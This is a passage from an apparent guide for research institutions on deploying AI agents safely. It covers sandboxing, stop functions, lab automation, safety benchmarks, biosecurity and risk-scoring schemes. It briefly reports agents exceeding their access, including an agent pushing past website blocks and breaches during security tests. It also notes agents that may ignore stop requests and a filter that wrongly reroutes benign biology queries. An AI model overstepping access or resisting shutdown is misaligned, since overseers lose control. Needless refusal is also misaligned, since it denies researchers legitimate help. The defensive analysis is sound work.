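Most research institutions don't run agents with reduced safeguards or test their hacking skills, so the Hugging Face attack and the breaches during security tests are a poor indication of what a laboratory should expect. The Medicare incident also seems to have been very rare, since OpenAI found it in a review of billions of test and training runs, but a review that large could easily have missed other incidents.

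The Medicare incident is more relevant because the task was ordinary. A health economist might well ask an agent to look up public spending on medicines, and many websites will block some of its requests. A laboratory should tell its agent to stop and report when a site blocks access. It should also set its software to pause the agent after repeated blocks, in case the agent doesn't follow the instruction.

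A list of approved websites would not have been enough, because a sensible list for this task would have included the Medicare portal. A better safeguard would be a tool that can only download published tables and cannot send the site anything else. This would be less flexible, but an economist who needs other data can apply for them.

Institutions also have to protect their own websites from other people's agents. The Medicare portal was an old system, and the responsible minister asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform. Many universities have similar portals left over from finished projects. Cyber Daily reports that security agencies from the Five Eyes countries advise organisations to deal with old systems, isolate those that don't need to be online and regularly review users' permissions.

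An institution can't count on an AI company to report a breach promptly either. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of its review and plans to introduce legislation in 2027. The review creates no reporting duty and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). In the meantime, an institution can write a notification deadline into its contract with its own supplier, but it has no contract with the companies whose agents visit its websites. To cover those agents, it needs its own monitoring and an inbox for security reports that somebody reads seven days a week.

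### What an agent may do and what it could do

The hospital laboratory from the validation example allows its agent only to read one folder of tumour data. But if the agent runs under an analyst's account that can open 14 projects' folders, send email and delete files on a shared drive, the agent can do these things too, even though the laboratory doesn't allow it to.

Burugupalli and colleagues call these its nominal and effective autonomy. They recommend assessing risk by effective autonomy, meaning everything the agent could plausibly reach through its tools, credentials and network connections if a safeguard failed or someone compromised the agent. By this measure, the laboratory's agent is high-risk, even though its written instructions describe a harmless system.

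The laboratory can close most of this gap in an afternoon or two:

1. It gives the agent its own account, which can read the tumour folder and write to an empty results folder. The log will then also distinguish the agent's actions from the analyst's.
2. It runs the agent in an isolated computing environment, or sandbox, that can't see the rest of the hospital's network.
3. It blocks all internet connections except those the task needs. *BioStudyBench* does something similar, mainly to prevent cheating: its agents can search certain databases and reach only listed public data sites, with general web search turned off.
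4. It issues passwords and access keys that expire when the task ends, and keeps them out of the files that the agent reads.
5. It sends the log to a computer where the agent can add entries but can't change or delete them.

An agent can still leak data through an approved site if it can upload files there, so the laboratory should permit only downloads. The laboratory also has to assess the model itself as a possible source of leaks. If the model runs on an outside company's servers, the sandbox needs a permanent connection to them, and everything the agent reads may pass through it.

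Technical limits are more dependable than good behaviour in tests. An agent that stayed out of a forbidden folder in every test might still enter it later, but an account without permission can't open the folder unless the access controls fail. The Hugging Face agents were also supposed to be isolated, so the laboratory should test the controls directly, for example by logging in as the agent and trying to open the forbidden folder, send an email and delete an original file.

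Strict limits can stop an agent from installing software or looking up an error message, so it will get stuck more often. Frustrated researchers may then turn to personal accounts on commercial services, which would be much worse. The institution can make this less likely by offering a secure environment with common software already installed and a quick way to request more access. It can also add permissions that staff grant repeatedly to the standard set-up and remove those that no agent has used for months.

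Finally, people need a reliable way to stop the agent. Closing the chat window may leave its jobs running on the cluster, and the agent may not comply if asked to stop. A stop function should suspend the agent's account, cancel its running and scheduled jobs, cut its network connection and preserve the log. Whenever the agent is working, at least one person should be able to use the stop function, and they should practise on a harmless run. If the agent controls laboratory equipment, the stop function must also leave the equipment in a safe state, since cutting the power to a heater is usually safe but cutting it to a freezer or a ventilation hood may not be.

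## What are the risks in the laboratory and in dangerous biology?

An agent connected to laboratory equipment can dispense the wrong volume, overheat a reaction or use up an irreplaceable sample. Most of these accidents also happen without AI, and a laboratory can prevent many of them with checks that don't depend on the language model. Deliberate misuse is much less likely but could be far worse, because an agent that teaches a beginner to grow cells might also help someone make a biological weapon. There is little good evidence on how much current models would help such a person.

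### From a written protocol to a robot arm

To run an experiment, an agent writes a protocol or a list of ingredients, software checks that the equipment can carry it out, and robots or technicians do the work. Instruments measure the result and send the data back to the agent, which plans the next round. The equipment may be in another city. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* describes a cloud laboratory as an automated laboratory that users run remotely through software.

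In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues at OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks describe such a system in detail. Ginkgo owns the cloud laboratory in Boston where the experiments took place. They wanted to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria) instead of in living cells.

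GPT-5 chose the chemicals and their amounts for each mixture, with 78 mixtures to a plate. It then analysed the results, wrote notebook entries and designed the next round. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' protocols and prepared and loaded the materials. They also bought chemicals that GPT-5 suggested and changed some solutions after it noted that identical mixtures were giving different results. Before the fourth of six rounds, they improved the DNA and lysate and gave GPT-5 internet access and a paper describing the best existing recipe.

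After six months, the best mixture made a fluorescent test protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 the other group had published. It also yielded 27% more protein per litre. These costs cover the ingredients but not the robots or staff.

GPT-5 was not responsible for all of the saving. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe, and the new protocol used less of both, apparently in fixed amounts that GPT-5 didn't choose. The best mixture cost about $390 less per litre than the earlier recipe, but only about $65 of that came from the other ingredients. GPT-5 probably helped mainly by finding mixtures that still gave a high yield with less lysate and DNA, which is useful but narrower than the headline suggests. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the improved mixtures on 12 other proteins, a standard test clearly showed only six of them.

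An autonomous laboratory may do well on one goal and fail on a closely related one. Ramakrishnan, writing in The Indian Express, describes a study in which such a laboratory found the best conditions for growing a strain of *E. coli* but not suitable conditions for making it produce glutamic acid. Growth is easy to measure, whereas glutamic acid production depends on several chemical pathways in the cell, and more bacteria don't necessarily produce more of it.

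### Anthropic's laboratory and its hardware standard

Anthropic has its own laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area, as its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, confirmed to Reuters in September 2026. The company does some experiments there and others with outside partners, according to the Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. A spokesperson said the laboratory isn't specifically for drug discovery. Anthropic credits its biology research lab with the first 3D structure of a vault, a large hollow particle, from a prokaryotic cell.

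One unnamed source told Reuters that Anthropic wants Claude to direct robots with limited human intervention. Kauderer-Abrams said the company was "in the very early innings" of automating laboratory work, and the spokesperson called human oversight essential for safety. Calling this a laboratory that Claude runs would therefore be wrong.

*Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a common way for agents to operate microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms. Anthropic says the standard cuts the time needed to connect equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. The company is giving early access to selected laboratories and manufacturers, partly to develop safety tests before making the standard open source.

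At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent used the standard to run a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras. R&D World reports Anthropic's claim that this made one kind of drug-dose experiment about three times faster. According to TecnoAndroid's *Claude entra in laboratorio*, the agent judged its first result too poor, made a correction and reran the experiment without human intervention, and the second result met the requirements.

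Repeating a bad run is normal laboratory practice, but the laboratory should set the quality standard beforehand and keep the data from both runs, so that the agent can't discard inconvenient results. The standard also lets agents recover from some hardware errors by themselves, which is useful if a plate has jammed. If the plate might have spilled, a person should check before the agent continues.

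### Ordinary laboratory accidents

GPT-5 made two mistakes in the Ginkgo experiment that got past the software's checks. In one plate, it overrode the required volume of a buffer to make room for other ingredients, so the reactions exceeded their total volume. In another, it made an error converting nanolitres to microlitres. Every well in that plate received only glucose and ribose, and none produced protein.

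Only two of 480 plates were flawed, but that low rate is for GPT-5 and the checking software combined. Some of GPT-5's designs failed the check, so Smith and colleagues had it generate twice as many as they needed. At two flawed plates per 480, a laboratory running 20 plates a week would get about four flawed plates a year. A plate of sugar is easy to replace, but losing the last tissue from a group of patients could end a study.

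An agent could also hurt someone by combining two chemicals that are safe separately but react violently together, or by sending both to the same waste container. It might reuse a pipette tip and carry cells from one well into the next. This contamination could damage the results without anyone noticing, because the affected wells might look as if they had responded to a drug.

An agent can also cause an accident without controlling any equipment. Suppose it tells a trainee to heat a flammable solvent but doesn't mention that the container should be in a fume hood. An experienced chemist would probably notice the omission, but the trainee may have asked the agent because they didn't know the procedure. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame in which more than 10% regularly used language models to design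 experiments or work out their details, and more than 30% had at least moderate trust in the suggestions.

### How much do models know about laboratory safety?

Models know many safety rules but often fail to apply them to a particular scene. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with images from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. The models first answered multiple-choice questions, then had to identify the hazards in 164 tasks, explain the danger and plan what to do. For the most dangerous tasks, the correct plan was to refuse.

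| | Multiple-choice score (%) | Open-ended safety score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.2 | 51.2 |

GPT-5.2 apparently underestimated the danger in about a third of the moderate- and high-risk tasks, while people did so in 5.5%. Sun and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 to write many of the tasks, which may have affected its score. Newer models would probably do better, but a laboratory shouldn't assume that they judge danger as well as people do.

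The older *LabSafety Bench* found a similar gap. GPT-4o answered up to 86.55% of the written multiple-choice questions correctly, but none of the 19 models scored above 70% at identifying hazards in realistic scenarios. Models tended to emphasise the most dramatic dangers and overlook others, and were weakest on mistakes people make when carrying out a procedure.

The small model GPT-4o-mini got the best score for identifying hazards, 67.85%, partly because it listed more of them. When Zhou and colleagues limited every model to the same number of hazards, the larger GPT-4o did better. Long lists can also be a problem in practice, because a technician who gets 20 warnings for every procedure may stop reading them.

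### Checks outside the model

The most reliable checks are those the agent can't override. Ginkgo's software checked that each design used available ingredients, permitted volumes and the right controls. GPT-5 couldn't write the robots' protocols. After one plate had too much liquid, staff added a rule to the software to prevent the same error.

A second language model, acting as a principal investigator, was less useful as a check. It scored GPT-5's designs in the first three rounds, but the best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs. The scores measured how promising the designs seemed, so this result doesn't show how well the model would detect hazards.

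*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for robot-run laboratories, would put each request from an agent through a fixed sequence of stages. The software reserves the equipment and records its state, simulates the procedure, and checks the result against limits on conditions such as temperature, pressure and robot arm position. The equipment starts only after these steps, and sensors then confirm the outcome. If any stage fails, the procedure stops.

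A separate controller enforces the limits while the equipment is running. Suppose a reaction must stay below 60 °C. The controller can restrict how fast the temperature *T* rises:

rate of heating ≤ *k* × (60 − *T*)

If *k* is 0.1 per minute, the reaction is allowed to warm by at most 1 °C per minute at 50 °C, by 0.2 °C per minute at 58 °C, and not at all at 60 °C. If the agent requests more heat than this, the controller reduces the heating only as much as needed to stay within the limit, regardless of the agent's reasons.

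This guarantee depends on working sensors and enough control over the reaction. Turning off the heater won't stop a reaction that produces its own heat, so the equipment may also need cooling. The controller can't detect that someone has loaded the wrong bottle, but scanning barcodes might catch that. *Safe-SDL* borrows from databases the practice of cancelling a failed operation, but a database can restore its previous state, while a laboratory can't unmix two chemicals. The framework is a design based on existing systems, and there is no evidence in the paper yet that laboratories using it have fewer accidents.

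A laboratory can take some precautions cheaply. It can test a new protocol with coloured water before using real samples, keep half of every irreplaceable sample out of the robot's reach, and fit an emergency stop that works without the agent's software. A person who knows the materials should approve any new combination of chemicals. Zitnik and colleagues likewise envisage scientists choosing which experiments to pursue, while AI keeps a record linking each result to its hypothesis.

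### Could AI help a novice make a biological weapon?

Much of the concern about misuse is that people now held back by a lack of training could get the skills they need from AI. Written instructions often leave out what experienced biologists learn by practice, such as how healthy cells look or why a procedure keeps failing. A model that gives accurate answers to repeated questions might supply some of this knowledge.

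The research organisation Active Site tested this in a randomised trial in 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group.

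Those percentages represent only about four and five people, respectively. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for AI's effect on completion runs from a reduction of more than three-quarters to nearly a tripling. The trial therefore found no clear benefit but didn't rule one out. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though no single difference was statistically significant. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

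The trial's results may not hold for 2026 models, which are considerably more capable. Its participants also did the work by hand with advice from a model, whereas an agent can now send instructions directly to laboratory equipment. Because the participants were novices, the trial also doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist.

The result is still somewhat reassuring about mid-2025 models, because about 94% of participants failed to complete the sequence with or without AI. But if the main obstacle was manual skill, a cloud laboratory could remove part of it by doing the manual work. Such laboratories should therefore verify who their customers are and have a biologist review unusual requests, whether from a person or an agent.

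### Developers' danger thresholds

AI developers set thresholds for dangerous biological capability and add safeguards when a model may have reached one. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is "High" if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. It is "Critical" if it could help an expert create a dangerous new kind of threat, or complete the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI has treated its leading models as High in biology since July 2025, including GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

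Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model hadn't crossed its CB-2 threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The two companies define their thresholds differently, so their ratings aren't directly comparable.

These are also largely the companies' own judgements. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic's assessment of the later Mythos 5.1 relied mostly on subjective evidence, that Anthropic had become less confident in that assessment, and that it disclosed no independent evaluation of chemical and biological risks. Outsiders did review a similar version of the model for several other risks. The criticism is fair, because an independent evaluator could examine the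 evidence confidentially and publish only its conclusion, which would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

Some signs of attempted or possible misuse have emerged, but they are hard for outsiders to assess. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found cases in which its systems could have been used to help develop biological weapons. Business Standard reports that some people were sceptical.

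### Screening DNA orders

Someone who gets dangerous advice from a model still needs physical materials. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it. This screening works whether a person or an agent designed the sequence, and doesn't depend on a model refusing dangerous requests.

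Software that screens nucleic acid orders for dangerous sequences has to keep up with AI protein design. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that this software could miss AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins, though they didn't produce the proteins and test whether they worked. After updates, the software caught about 97% of the versions that were most likely to work.

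The 2024 US screening framework relied on conditions attached to federal research funding, so it didn't directly bind every seller or buyer, and some companies may not screen orders. A May 2025 executive order called for the framework to be revised. A research institution can make sure its own orders are screened by buying only from companies that do so. It should also require a person to approve every order, since an agent with a purchasing account could order the wrong sequence or a dangerous one.

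### Vetted access and wrongful refusals

Safeguards against misuse can also block legitimate biomedical work. Vaccine research may involve the same virus as weapons research, and toxicology is a routine part of drug development. According to Forkast, Claude Fable 5 passes questions about virology, toxicology, molecular design and drug design to the less capable Opus 5.

Anthropic retrained its filter to recognise more harmless questions, which cut its rerouting of benign biology-related queries by roughly 85%. But the improvement mainly concerns everyday health and education questions, and the figure doesn't measure the share of legitimate research requests that the filter still diverts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but said that researchers in biology and chemistry would remain limited to Opus-class models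 for now.

Rerouting also creates a problem for agents, because a toxicology question halfway through an analysis may go to a different model from the one the laboratory used to validate the agent. Before choosing a model, a laboratory could try 100 of its own routine requests and count how many the system refuses or reroutes.

Vetted access is the main alternative to blocking everyone. Anthropic developed a programme with the US government to give approved life scientists access to its Mythos models, and had enrolled the first participants by August. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said enrolment for Mythos 5.1's advanced biology capabilities would open soon, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a newer model available to vetted organisations.

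Vetted access is better than a blanket refusal, but a large drug company will find it easier to prove its credentials than a small laboratory or an independent researcher. Vetting the account holder also doesn't establish what every request is for. Someone who steals an approved scientist's password, or succeeds with a prompt injection, could use the same access. A laboratory with such access should therefore reserve it for the projects that need it and use an ordinary model for everything else.

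## How much autonomy should each task get, and in what order should tasks be handed over?

An agent should get the most freedom in tasks where people can easily notice and undo its mistakes and where those mistakes can't affect patients. An institution should hand over its most frequent tasks first, because they soon give staff enough cases to judge the agent's reliability. Several published schemes turn these judgements into a score or a class. They help to sort tasks and show where colleagues disagree, but their designers chose the numbers by judgement rather than from accident data.

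### A ten-step ladder and a risk score

The most detailed scheme for biomedical work is part of VITAL, the framework for validating agents in drug development. Burugupalli and colleagues first place the agent on a scale of numbered levels. Its level number is its base risk, and an agent that fits between two levels can get a score halfway between them.

| Step | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
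| 1 | Retrieves information | Searches a trial protocol |
| 2 | Summarises | Extracts the schedule of visits |
| 3 | Points out patterns | Notes that the visits are close together |
| 4 | Applies fixed rules | Scores the burden on patients with a set formula |
| 5 | Recommends | Ranks possible outcome measures |
| 6 | Recommends using context | Ranks hospitals by staffing and competing trials |
| 7 | Carries out approved actions | Sends follow-ups to trial sites |
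| 8 | Plans and acts towards a goal | Works through open monitoring findings until they are closed |
| 9 | Balances competing goals | Divides monitoring between sites by cost, speed and risk |
| 10 | Changes its own behaviour over time | Updates its scoring rules as it learns |

The team then multiplies the base risk by three factors:

score = base risk × reversibility × transparency × effect on patients

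| Factor | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Easy to undo | Partly reversible | Hard to undo | – |
| Transparency | Clear how the agent got its result | Partly explainable | Hard to explain or challenge | – |
| Effect on patients | None plausible | Indirect | Affects who is eligible | Direct care or a safety-critical action |

A score under 5 is low, 5 to under 10 is moderate, 10 to under 20 is high, 20 to under 35 is very high, and 35 or more is critical. The class determines how much testing, documentation and monitoring the agent needs.

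Uses that affect patients also have a minimum risk class, whatever their score. An agent that affects who can join a trial is at least high-risk. An agent involved in direct care or safety-critical actions is at least very high-risk, and it is critical if it is also on step 7 or above. Without these minimums, an agent on step 6 that recommended which patients to enrol could score 9, which is moderate.

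Burugupalli and colleagues score an agent before accounting for any safeguards, so a plan to have someone review its output doesn't lower the score. This is sensible because reviewers miss many errors. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates companies' own agents on twelve dimensions, counts autonomy as low if a person must approve every action. Under that rule, a company could improve an agent's rating by adding an approval step, even if everyone approves the actions without reading them.

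### Four tasks scored

Burugupalli and colleagues scored the cohort study in the next table themselves. The other three scores apply their rules to common tasks.

| Task | Calculation | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a protocol for office staff | 2 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 2 | Low |
| A cohort study in which the agent plans the analysis | 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10 | High |
| Screening patients for a trial with fixed rules | 4 × 1 × 1 × 1.5 = 6 | Moderate by score, raised to high |
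| Sending follow-ups to trial sites automatically | 7 × 1.25 × 1 × 1.25 = 10.9 | High |

The protocol summary gets a low score because staff can compare it with the original and nobody uses it to treat patients. If nurses gave doses from the same summary, the patient factor would be 3. The score would rise only to 6, but the minimum class would be very high.

The cohort study uses AstraZeneca's system for analysing patient data. Even with read-only access, four checkpoints and a notebook that others can rerun, the system is high-risk because it plans the analysis itself and its results may influence which trials the company runs. If an analyst planned everything and the software only applied fixed rules, the base risk would be about 4 and the score 5, which is moderate.

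The arithmetic puts eligibility screening in too low a class. Fixed rules are easy to inspect, and a doctor can correct the patient list before anyone enrols. But a wrong rule, such as treating a missing kidney test as normal, affects every patient it applies to, so it makes sense to raise the class to high.

The score for site follow-ups depends on how reversible the scorer considers them. Someone who considers a follow-up only partly reversible, because an email can't be unsent, will choose a factor of 1.25 and get 10.9. Someone who thinks a second email can correct the first might choose 1.0 and get 8.75, which is moderate. Both views are reasonable. The office could also score routine reminders separately from messages about side effects, and let the agent send only the reminders by itself.

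### How far can an institution trust the score?

The score separates very different tasks well. When Burugupalli and colleagues recalculated their four examples with larger and smaller factors, choosing trial sites always scored lowest and comparing trial designs always scored highest.

The classes were much less stable. With the smaller factors, three of the four examples dropped a class. The cohort study fell from 10 to 8.8, which moved it into the moderate class. It now ranked above a system that suggests how to rescue slow recruitment, which fell from 11.7 to 8.0. Burugupalli and colleagues say that the factors are illustrative and that organisations should set their own.

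A score of 10 doesn't mean that an agent is twice as dangerous as one with a score of 5, because the ladder ranks ways of working and nobody has shown that step 8 carries twice the risk of step 4. The formula also leaves out how often the agent acts, so an agent that sends ten messages a year gets the same score as one that sends ten thousand.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) shows how much an agent's class can depend on the weights and cap a designer chooses. Its formula multiplies the agent's impact by its autonomy and adds an amount for its tools. It gives the two parts weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and caps the amount for tools. An agent that can only read data but has 60 tools scores 9.2, which puts it in the lowest of three classes. Without the weights and the cap, it would score 32, near the top, a result the paper treats as wrong. A hospital might disagree, because each tool that reads patient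 data is a possible source of a leak.

Scoring is useful mainly because people have to write down their assumptions. A team could score each task twice, once with the most lenient factors anyone can defend and once with the strictest. If both scores fall in the same class, the team doesn't need to agree on the factors. For example, changing the patient factor for choosing trial sites from "none plausible" to "indirect" would raise the score only from 6.9 to 8.6, which is still moderate. If the scores fall in different classes, the team should use the higher class until it has better evidence.

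### Four tiers for healthcare agents

Xu and colleagues, who surveyed 223 studies of healthcare agents, use a simpler scheme based on potential harm to patients:

- R0 covers administrative and operational work.
- R1 covers giving information to patients.
- R2 covers support for clinical decisions.
- R3 covers direct intervention and time-critical actions.

They also list minimum controls for four levels of autonomy. An agent that only makes suggestions needs traceable sources and a log. If it writes drafts, a person must sign them off, and the system must keep drafts separate from approved documents. An agent that takes actions needs narrow permissions, automatic checks and explicit authorisation for high-risk actions. If it completes whole tasks without approval at each step, it also needs a predefined scope, live monitoring, a way to stop it immediately and regular safety evaluations.

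Xu and colleagues put biomedical research in R0, the lowest tier, so the cohort study that VITAL rates as high-risk would get their lowest rating. The schemes differ because VITAL also counts how much of the work the agent plans for itself. R0 seems too low for a study that could influence who can join a trial. Xu and colleagues also start their controls for agents that act at R1, which leaves out research agents, even though they describe some of these as acting. Eligibility screening is hard to place because it could count as administration (R0) or as support for a clinical decision (R2).

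One advantage of the simpler scheme is that two people can apply it in a minute and will often agree. An institution could use it to find the tasks that clearly affect patients, then use VITAL's questions for the rest.

*Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) uses the same labels, R0 to R3, to grade each action by how easy it is to reverse and how far its effects reach. Searching a calendar is R0, drafting an email is R1, sending it outside the organisation is R2, and permanently deleting a file is R3. The same tool can get different grades, because looking up one record is less risky than exporting all of them. The paper offers these grades as research labels, not a security standard, but they are a practical guide to permissions. For example, the trial office could let its agent draft any message but require approval before it sends one about a side effect.

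### Should people keep some tasks whatever the score?

VITAL's classes determine how much evidence an agent needs, and none of them rules out a use. An agent that rejected grant applications by itself would be on step 7. Its decisions would be hard to undo or challenge, and it would have no direct effect on patients. Its score would be 7 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 15.75, which is high but lower than that of the system that compares trial designs. The score doesn't cover whether a funder should let software make this decision at all.

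Hosseini and colleagues give two precedents for leaving funding and publication decisions, and some entry-level work, to people. Schools still teach children to write by hand, although typing is faster, because handwriting helps them learn. Society has also long held that some decisions, such as whether to kill someone, are too serious to leave to machines.

The comparison with killing is weak for grants and papers, since a rejected applicant can apply again. A better reason for people to keep making these decisions is that funders and journals might all use similar models. Human panels make many mistakes, but different ones, so an unusual idea that one panel rejects may appeal to another. If every funder used the same model, the idea might be rejected everywhere.

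The handwriting comparison works better for the entry-level work that trains students, such as protein-interaction experiments or the analysis of qualitative data.

Hosseini and colleagues also acknowledge the case against such rules. Bans would slow research, perhaps greatly, and it is hard to defend keeping a job for people when a machine does it better. They cite otto-SR, an agent for systematic reviews, whose developers claim that it did twelve work-years of reviewing in two days. Even if the true figure were a tenth of that, patients could lose out if a university did all its reviews by hand for the sake of its students. Human funding panels are also slow and often disagree about the same proposal, so an applicant could reasonably prefer a well-tested agent.

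Keeping the final decision on grants and papers with people seems right for now, because deciding takes little time compared with reading and checking, and an agent can help with both of those. The need to train students justifies some limits on automation, but not a ban. A student may learn a great deal from the first 20 protein experiments and very little from the next 200, so a laboratory could have students do the first 20 and automate the rest. Nobody knows the right number yet, and Hosseini and colleagues call for studies of what happens when researchers delegate such work.

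### Which tasks should go first?

Other industries offer some advice on the order. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer systems, recommends starting with actions that are frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for company agents, defines five levels of readiness and advises most companies to begin with agents that only retrieve and summarise information or prepare actions for a person to approve. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), on small and medium-sized companies, also lists tasks to avoid, including dismissing staff, making payments autonomously and controlling safety systems.

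Task frequency matters because people need a record of an agent's work before they can trust it. A trial office that sends 50 follow-ups a week can collect 300 cases in six weeks, and if none fail, that would show a failure rate below 1%. A team that does two cohort studies a month would need twelve and a half years to collect as many, and the model would change many times before then. An agent can't build a long enough record on rare tasks to justify much autonomy, so people should keep approving that work at fixed checkpoints.

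For a hospital research office, a sensible order would be:

1. summarising protocols and finding missing documents;
2. reminding trial sites about overdue paperwork;
3. planning and running cohort studies, with approval at each main stage;
4. screening patients for trials, with a doctor confirming every patient the agent selects and staff checking a sample of those it rejects.

The reminders come before the cohort studies, although the reminders can score slightly higher. They are frequent and simple, and a mistake in one is usually obvious to the recipient.

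### A handover in four stages

An institution can hand over each task in stages. The agent first does the work alongside people, but its output has no effect. Next, it prepares actions and a person approves each one. It then acts by itself within fixed limits, and finally people check only a sample of its work. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work that people and agents share, has a similar sequence of stages called shadow, trial and production.

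CHAP recommends basing promotion on evidence such as how often the agent agrees with people, how often they override it and how many incidents it causes. It sets no thresholds because these depend on the field. The table gives thresholds that a trial office might choose for its follow-up agent. A serious error by this agent could be sending a patient's name to the wrong hospital.

| Stage | Start when | Move on when |
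|---|---|---|
| Run beside people | The context of use is written down, the agent passes tests on old cases, and its account can't send anything | It handles 300 cases without a serious error, and staff can explain every disagreement |
| Approve every action | Reviewers see the evidence for each message and have time to read it | It handles 300 more cases without a serious error, and reviewers catch at least 16 of 20 planted errors |
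| Act within limits | Software restricts the types and number of messages, and staff have practised stopping the agent | It works for 12 weeks without a serious error |
| Audit by sample | Someone other than the agent's daily user picks messages at random and checks them | It stays here until an audit finds a serious error or the system changes |

The planted errors help show whether a low override rate means the agent is good or the reviewers are inattentive. For agents that analyse data, the office could also require that someone else be able to replay the computation, a condition taken from Pham and Hy's stages of validation.

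Running the agent beside people also exposes problems in the existing process. *The Integrator Advantage* points out that these include corrections employees make without recording them. For instance, a coordinator may know that one hospital's contact list is wrong and send that hospital's messages elsewhere, while the agent would follow the list.

Hospitals already use this method for other kinds of AI. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a system in Britain's National Health Service whose results were at first hidden from doctors while the team chose its settings and prepared its safety documents. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4*, studies that hide results this way typically qualify for a faster form of IRB review in the United States, but the board still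 has to decide whether the system is a medical device.

A silent run can't test how the agent handles an angry or confusing answer, because the agent never sends its message and no hospital replies. It also can't test whether staff will trust the agent too much. The second stage tests both, while a person can still stop each message.

Before the third stage, the office should sort the agent's decisions into those that need approval beforehand, those that need review afterwards and those that need neither, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* recommends. High-risk tasks may never get past the second stage, which needn't count as a failure.

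Promotion should also be reversible. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* recommends returning an agent to silent running if it starts taking more unsupported actions or if the data that staff use to monitor it change. An agent should also return to silent running when its model is replaced, at least until the new model has passed the old tests.

This approach is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI in clinical use, finds that silent trials vary widely in method and have no formal guidance. It also finds little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire their systems. Few healthcare agents have reached clinical testing or use. Xu and colleagues found 103 studies that relied mainly on benchmarks, but only six pilot deployments and six prospective studies with real patients.

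### ChatInvent at AstraZeneca

ChatInvent, one of the better-documented agents in everyday use, helps AstraZeneca's chemists design molecules and plan how to make them. *Democratising real-world drug discovery through agentic AI* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes how it grew from a prototype into a system for a larger group of scientists. A chemist can ask for molecules similar to a known drug but less soluble in fat. ChatInvent finds the drug's structure, generates variants, scores them and suggests how to synthesise the best ones.

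The prototype was a single agent. As its tasks became more complex, the team replaced it with a supervising agent that gives parts of each request to specialists in design, synthesis and data handling. Both versions answered 33 test questions three times each. The new version was faster, processed less text and completed more requests in full. It made more errors when calling its tools, though it usually corrected them, and it chose a wrong sequence of tools slightly more often.

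Many of the problems were mundane. The agent tried to solve chemistry problems itself when it should have used its tools. It also altered file paths, and the supervisor cut off the ends of long codes that describe molecules. The team fixed most of these faults with stricter instructions or by changing what the agents passed to one another, and some disappeared with a newer model, but long conversations remain difficult.

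ChatInvent could be on step 5 of VITAL's ladder, because it only makes recommendations, or on step 8, because it plans its own actions. All three factors could be 1.0, because its work is easy to reject, its actions are visible, and the molecules are far from any patient. Its score would then be 5 or 8, both moderate, which makes it a good early choice for a drug company.

ChatInvent shows its steps as it works, including the tools it chooses and the inputs it gives them, so that users can judge whether it has understood the request. This is useful, but one aim of ChatInvent is to open expert tools to scientists who haven't learned to use them, and they are the least able to spot a badly chosen setting.

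The test is also small, and even 33 correct answers out of 33 would rule out only failure rates above about 9%. He and colleagues say the questions don't cover every way of using the tools or wording a request. They don't report how many people use ChatInvent, what it cost or how much time it saves, and most of them own shares in AstraZeneca.

The team changed the underlying model twice, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then to GPT-4o, and was preparing to move to GPT-5. Each change took at least a week of adjusting instructions and testing, which is a useful figure for planning.

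### Staff and cost

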